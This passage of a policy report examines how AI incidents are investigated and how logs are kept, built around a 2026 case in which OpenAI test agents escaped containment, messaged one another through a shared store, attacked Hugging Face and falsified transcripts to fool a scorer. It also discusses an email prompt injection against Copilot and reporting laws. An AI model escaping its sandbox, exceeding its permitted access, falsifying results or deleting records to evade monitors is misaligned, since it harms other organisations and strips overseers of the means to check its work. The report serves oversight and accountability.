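| Messages on the German wiki | from May 24 | late August | about 3 months |
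| Earliest known break-in by Claude | January | August | 6 to 8 months |

If the developers had erased their logs after 30 days, they would have lost the start of four of these six incidents before anyone noticed. Keeping logs for six months might not have been enough for the January break-in. Keeping them for one year would have covered all six, but the table probably understates how long discovery can take. Once a company has deleted the records of an incident, it is much less likely to discover that incident, so the longest delays are the least likely to appear in a table like this.

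Storage costs are a poor reason to delete transcripts of test agents. At 2 million tokens each and about four characters per token, the 1,300 July transcripts would take up about 10 gigabytes. Even 50,000 transcripts of 10 million tokens each would need only about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Complete copies of the machines and their network traffic would take far more space, so a developer might reasonably keep those for less time.

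### Microsoft's explanation of a stolen key

In the spring and summer of 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations, including the US State Department. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that gave access to the accounts.

Microsoft said that September that a system had crashed in April 2021 and that a flaw had left the key in a snapshot of its memory. Staff had then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the hackers could have used an engineer's account to take it. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs showing the theft, because of its retention policies, and called its account the "most probable mechanism".

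The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts set up to study major cyber incidents, criticised this explanation in a report released in April 2024. Microsoft had not found any snapshot that contained the key. It told the board in November 2023 that its September post was inaccurate, but did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. In the revised post, Microsoft said it had found no such snapshot but still thought staff errors had probably let the key out of its secure system.

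In its original post, Microsoft admitted that it had no direct evidence of the theft, but it presented the key's presence in the snapshot as something its investigation had established. If it had stated its confidence in each step separately, readers could have seen that the explanation also depended on a snapshot nobody had found.

Separate estimates also help because uncertainty accumulates. Suppose an explanation has three steps, and each is 80 percent likely if the earlier ones are true. The whole explanation is then only about 51 percent likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Investigators should state their confidence in each important step and promptly correct the published version when that confidence changes. Hugging Face did this fairly well in July 2026, when it took 11 days to replace its first account of how the agents got in.

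The case also shows why victims need their own logs. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid Microsoft for a licence that included more detailed records of who had opened its email. Customers on cheaper licences did not have those records.

Microsoft cooperated with the board, which had no power to demand evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so they were not available to investigate when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

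### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission can now demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer has complied. It can also test the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could plausibly cover raw transcripts, although the Act does not mention transcripts. Its provisions on general-purpose models do not explicitly allow investigators to enter a developer's offices.

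The EU's code of practice for these models is more precise and sets a deadline for the first report that depends on the type of harm. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

| Serious incident involving the model | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | within 2 days |
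| Serious cybersecurity breach | within 5 days |
| Death | within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | within 15 days |

The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The updates matter because early findings are often wrong or incomplete. Wijk and colleagues did not learn about the falsified tool results until their third visit, almost four weeks after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, so a single report within five days would have omitted those results.

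The code asks for the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but it is much less specific about the evidence behind that analysis. When the code was still in draft, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) pointed out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the EU had not described how developers should analyse a root cause or which information they should use. A developer could therefore send a clear and detailed account without giving regulators the records they would need to check it.

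Developers that sign the code must keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. This rule covers the file a company opens after it notices an incident, but not the ordinary logs from the months before. The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest, and it would not normally apply to a developer's own cybersecurity tests.

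It is also uncertain whether the July attack counts as a serious incident under the Act. Nobody died, and Hugging Face reported limited access to customer data. The main model, HPIM, was never on the market, and it is unclear whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. The case for a report is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, was also involved. If the five-day deadline applied and ran from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, the first report would have been due on July 25.

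### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

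Most of the incidents that count as critical involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The category closest to what the July agents did covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The July agents falsified their transcripts, but apparently to fool an automated scorer, so their behaviour would be hard to fit into this category.

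SB 53 gives the emergency services office no power of its own to demand raw logs or send investigators. The law has a useful rule on redactions, but it covers the safety documents developers must publish, not outside reviews. A developer that removes material must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the original for five years. If the same rule had applied to the October review of OpenAI's monitoring, readers would have known whether the public summary was missing anything important.

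New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Regulators will hear about incidents sooner than in California, but they should expect the first report to contain less. Seventy-two hours after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, it was still shutting down work with HPIM's model family and had not yet agreed terms with the outside reviewers.

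A short deadline also doesn't prevent late discovery. Under either state's law, the reporting period for the January break-in would have begun only when Anthropic found it in August, so neither deadline would give a company a reason to search its old logs.

### Who can demand the logs now

Other US authorities may be able to get raw records through more general powers. A criminal investigation can use subpoenas and search warrants, and The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also compel companies to produce documents. It has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

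Both agencies have stronger powers than METR, but the FBI looks for crimes and the FTC for unfair or deceptive business practices. Neither needs to find out why a model attacked another company or whether it would do so again, and neither has to publish what it learns.

Alabama has also opened an official investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). This entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents is a weak source, because an AI system wrote the summary. The summary combines separate incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in one sentence, so readers could think all three companies' models attacked Hugging Face. Ezell and colleagues had warned that databases like this rely on news articles and voluntary reports, so they lack the logs needed to establish causes.

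Members of Congress have mostly had to request information. Representative Greg Casar led a request to OpenAI on August 10. In a follow-up letter, his office noted that OpenAI had responded by pointing to its conference talk, its blog post and technical reports, and the METR and Redwood investigation. OpenAI had set the dates for that investigation itself.

In a letter dated September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained that OpenAI may have limited the outside review, which had data from only "a single week of the rogue operation". Nearly all the records did come from a single week, although the formal window was longer. A letter from one senator puts public pressure on a company, but a subpoena requires a committee.

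MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, describes a coalition's request for an executive branch inquiry supported by independent auditors. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, argues that the government should examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Such an inquiry would need records from many weeks and probably several companies, since the logs of one attack can't show whether the same weakness exists elsewhere.

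### The bills and a possible investigative agency

Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, drew attention after the attack. Both were still proposals in early September 2026. The Indian Express described the AI Kill Switch Act as bipartisan legislation that would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative from Virginia who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said developers should have to report both incidents and "containment failures".

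Reporting containment failures could make a large difference, because most of California's categories apply only after someone has been hurt. A containment failure happens when an agent gets out of the environment meant to hold it, whether or not it harms anyone. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents that were using Artifactory to communicate and reach other machines. A law covering containment failures would probably have required a report then, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

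The drawback is that agents often test the limits of their environments, so a regulator could receive thousands of minor reports and miss the serious ones. To address this, a law could require a short standard entry for each case and a full report only when an agent reached the internet, gained administrator access or affected another organisation.

Some experts want a permanent federal agency to investigate AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports a proposal for a body modelled on the NTSB, with subpoena power, clear rules on when to open an investigation and protection for confidential information. Such a body could have made the decisions that OpenAI made in July, including which dates to cover and which staff to interview. It would need staff who could analyse thousands of transcripts, but Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack that expertise.

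The White House accord that AI companies signed in September commits them to independent external auditors, but it is voluntary, as Tom's Guide notes. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that evaluators working inside an AI company should have no other significant business with it. Accenture, the consulting firm that is Anthropic's first such evaluator, would not meet that standard because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation.

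### What METR asked for

According to The Decoder, METR proposed in its July plan that developers systematically track cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in its Frontier Risk Report.

Some of the questions concern the behaviour itself, including which safeguards were active, and the August review adopted close versions of most of these. The rest concern the behaviour's origin. Investigators would try to trace it to particular training runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

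To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, to interview staff, and to be able to run every model involved. It also wants them to use AI models to search training data for similar incidents. In the July case, such a search could have shown how often OpenAI had rewarded agents for communicating without permission. OpenAI later did some of this work itself, but outsiders have not checked it.

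For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. If a model trained without the rewarded cases no longer looked for other agents, that would be strong evidence that those cases had contributed to the behaviour. The test is expensive because it requires training a model again. To reduce the cost, researchers could repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, but a smaller model might never have behaved like HPIM.

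METR also suggests narrower early investigations, which could establish basic facts sooner. The August review is an investigation of this kind, but it would be a poor final account.

### What Ezell and colleagues asked for

Ezell and colleagues start with possible causes and work back to the records needed to check them. They divide the causes into three groups. System factors come from how a developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

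System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors all appear in the July attack. OpenAI had trained HPIM for persistence and collaboration, which is a system factor. The impossible tasks and the shared Artifactory store were contextual factors. The agents made a cognitive error of understanding when they concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts.

Ezell and colleagues match each group with the records that could reveal it. Records of a model's reasoning and actions, with timestamps, can help with all three groups. Design documents and change logs, which list what a developer changed between versions of a model, mainly help with system factors. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts without individual timestamps, and training was outside their scope. They could therefore say a lot about context and reasoning but very little about the system.

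The paper also separates what a developer should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask.

| Type of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model version, public documentation and basic settings | Training details, change logs and, in severe cases, access to the model |
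| Tools | What each tool was and what the agent could do with it | What the agent did with it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The last entry would have been especially useful in July. If OpenAI had recorded Artifactory's state before, during and after the tests, reviewers could have checked whether agents had deleted messages.

In 2025, researchers discovered that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what an attacker could do. But outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two problems need different fixes, and records of the model's reasoning could help to distinguish them.

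METR largely agrees with Ezell and colleagues about transcripts, interviews aside, and about access to the models. They differ mainly on timing. METR's plan mostly concerns what outsiders should be able to do after a serious incident, whereas Ezell and colleagues also specify what companies should save before anyone knows there has been one. Both are necessary, because outsiders can't examine a log that the company has deleted. Neither plan can force a developer to take part, and Ezell and colleagues say that without new regulation, theirs would depend on voluntary cooperation.

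### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping complete logs. A personal agent's records might include medical letters, bank details and messages from people who never agreed to use it. Ezell and colleagues accept that developers should not keep everything forever. They suggest keeping logs for a standard period, and for longer after a suspected incident or when an agent does something riskier, such as making purchases or financial decisions. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies.

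Some approved business customers can arrange for OpenAI or Anthropic to store none of their data. This protects the customer's secrets, but it may make a detailed investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues propose limiting who qualifies. A less drastic option would be to keep a record of which tools an agent used and when, without the content. Investigators could then establish, for example, that an agent had sent an email at 3 a.m., but probably not why.

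US aviation investigations separate access to evidence from its publication. Cockpit recorders pick up private conversation, sometimes from people about to die. NTSB investigators can listen to the whole recording, but US law forbids the agency from releasing the audio. It publishes a transcript of the parts it considers relevant to the accident. OpenAI's limit of 30 direct quotations from its agents' reasoning had a similar purpose, but it was set by the company under investigation. An independent body should set such limits after hearing the company's objections.

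Security is a good reason to control where investigators read the logs. Agent transcripts can contain passwords and working attack methods, and a central government archive of them would attract attackers. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators use models on the developer's premises or through specially restricted connections. This avoids sending sensitive files elsewhere, but it leaves investigators dependent on the company's equipment, as the reviewers at OpenAI were.

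Some types of record reveal more trade secrets than others. A competitor might learn from a change log how a developer trained its best model, but it would learn almost nothing useful from the time at which an agent stole a password. Developers therefore have a better case for restricting change logs than for restricting such timestamps. In its reply to criticism of the August review, quoted by The Indian Express, OpenAI said it would use what it had learned to improve support for future independent investigations. It did not defend its limits as a way to protect trade secrets.

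Companies may also worry that honest records will be used against them in court. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents and sharing what they know. After Flight 1282, Homendy similarly worried that asking Boeing for the names of individual workers would make people afraid to talk, and she told her staff to protect the workers' identities.

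US law reduces this fear in aviation by barring people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence, though they can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to speak openly to investigators while still letting victims prove what happened. The rule would do little for a company whose logs are themselves damaging, so it would have to come with a duty to keep logs.

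### Grading one sentence from the August report

Better records will still leave some doubt, and investigators need a consistent way to express it. US intelligence agencies follow a directive, ICD 203, that assigns a range of probabilities to each common expression of likelihood.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20 to 45% |
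| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% |
| Likely | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely | 80 to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 99% |

The directive distinguishes probability, which is how likely something is, from confidence (low, moderate or high), which is how good the evidence for that estimate is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing on heads. Someone who knows nothing about two tennis players might also give each a 50 percent chance of winning, but with low confidence, because a little information could change the estimate a lot. The directive bars analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers tend to confuse them.

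Wijk and colleagues wrote that it was "unlikely that our message board dump was materially altered" by agents, but that they could not rule it out. On the US scale, "unlikely" would mean a 20 to 45 percent chance that agents had significantly changed one of the review's two main sources. The reviewers were not using this scale and almost certainly meant something lower, but readers can't tell whether they meant 2 percent or 30.

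Their sentence also covers two periods with very different evidence. The reviewers had good transcripts up to July 13 but almost none from the following week, when agents had the means to gain administrator access. A graded version might read:

- There is almost no chance that agents materially altered the board before July 13. Confidence in this estimate is moderate, because the transcripts cover most of the activity but the search may have missed a successful attempt.
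- It is very unlikely that agents materially altered it between July 13 and July 20. Confidence in this estimate is low, because agents could have obtained the necessary access and there are few records of what they did with it.

These grades are a judgement based on the published evidence, and the reviewers might choose others. At the top of both ranges, the combined chance of alteration would be 24 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.80), and about four-fifths of that would come from the second period. A reader could then see that transcripts or server logs from July 13 to 20 would be the most useful additional evidence.

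The possible alteration of the board also affects some findings more than others. If agents deleted messages, the true total was higher, and "more than 70,000" would still be correct. But the reviewers relied on the board when they said they had seen no agent claim success at ambitious tampering, and an agent that had learned to delete messages could have deleted such a claim.
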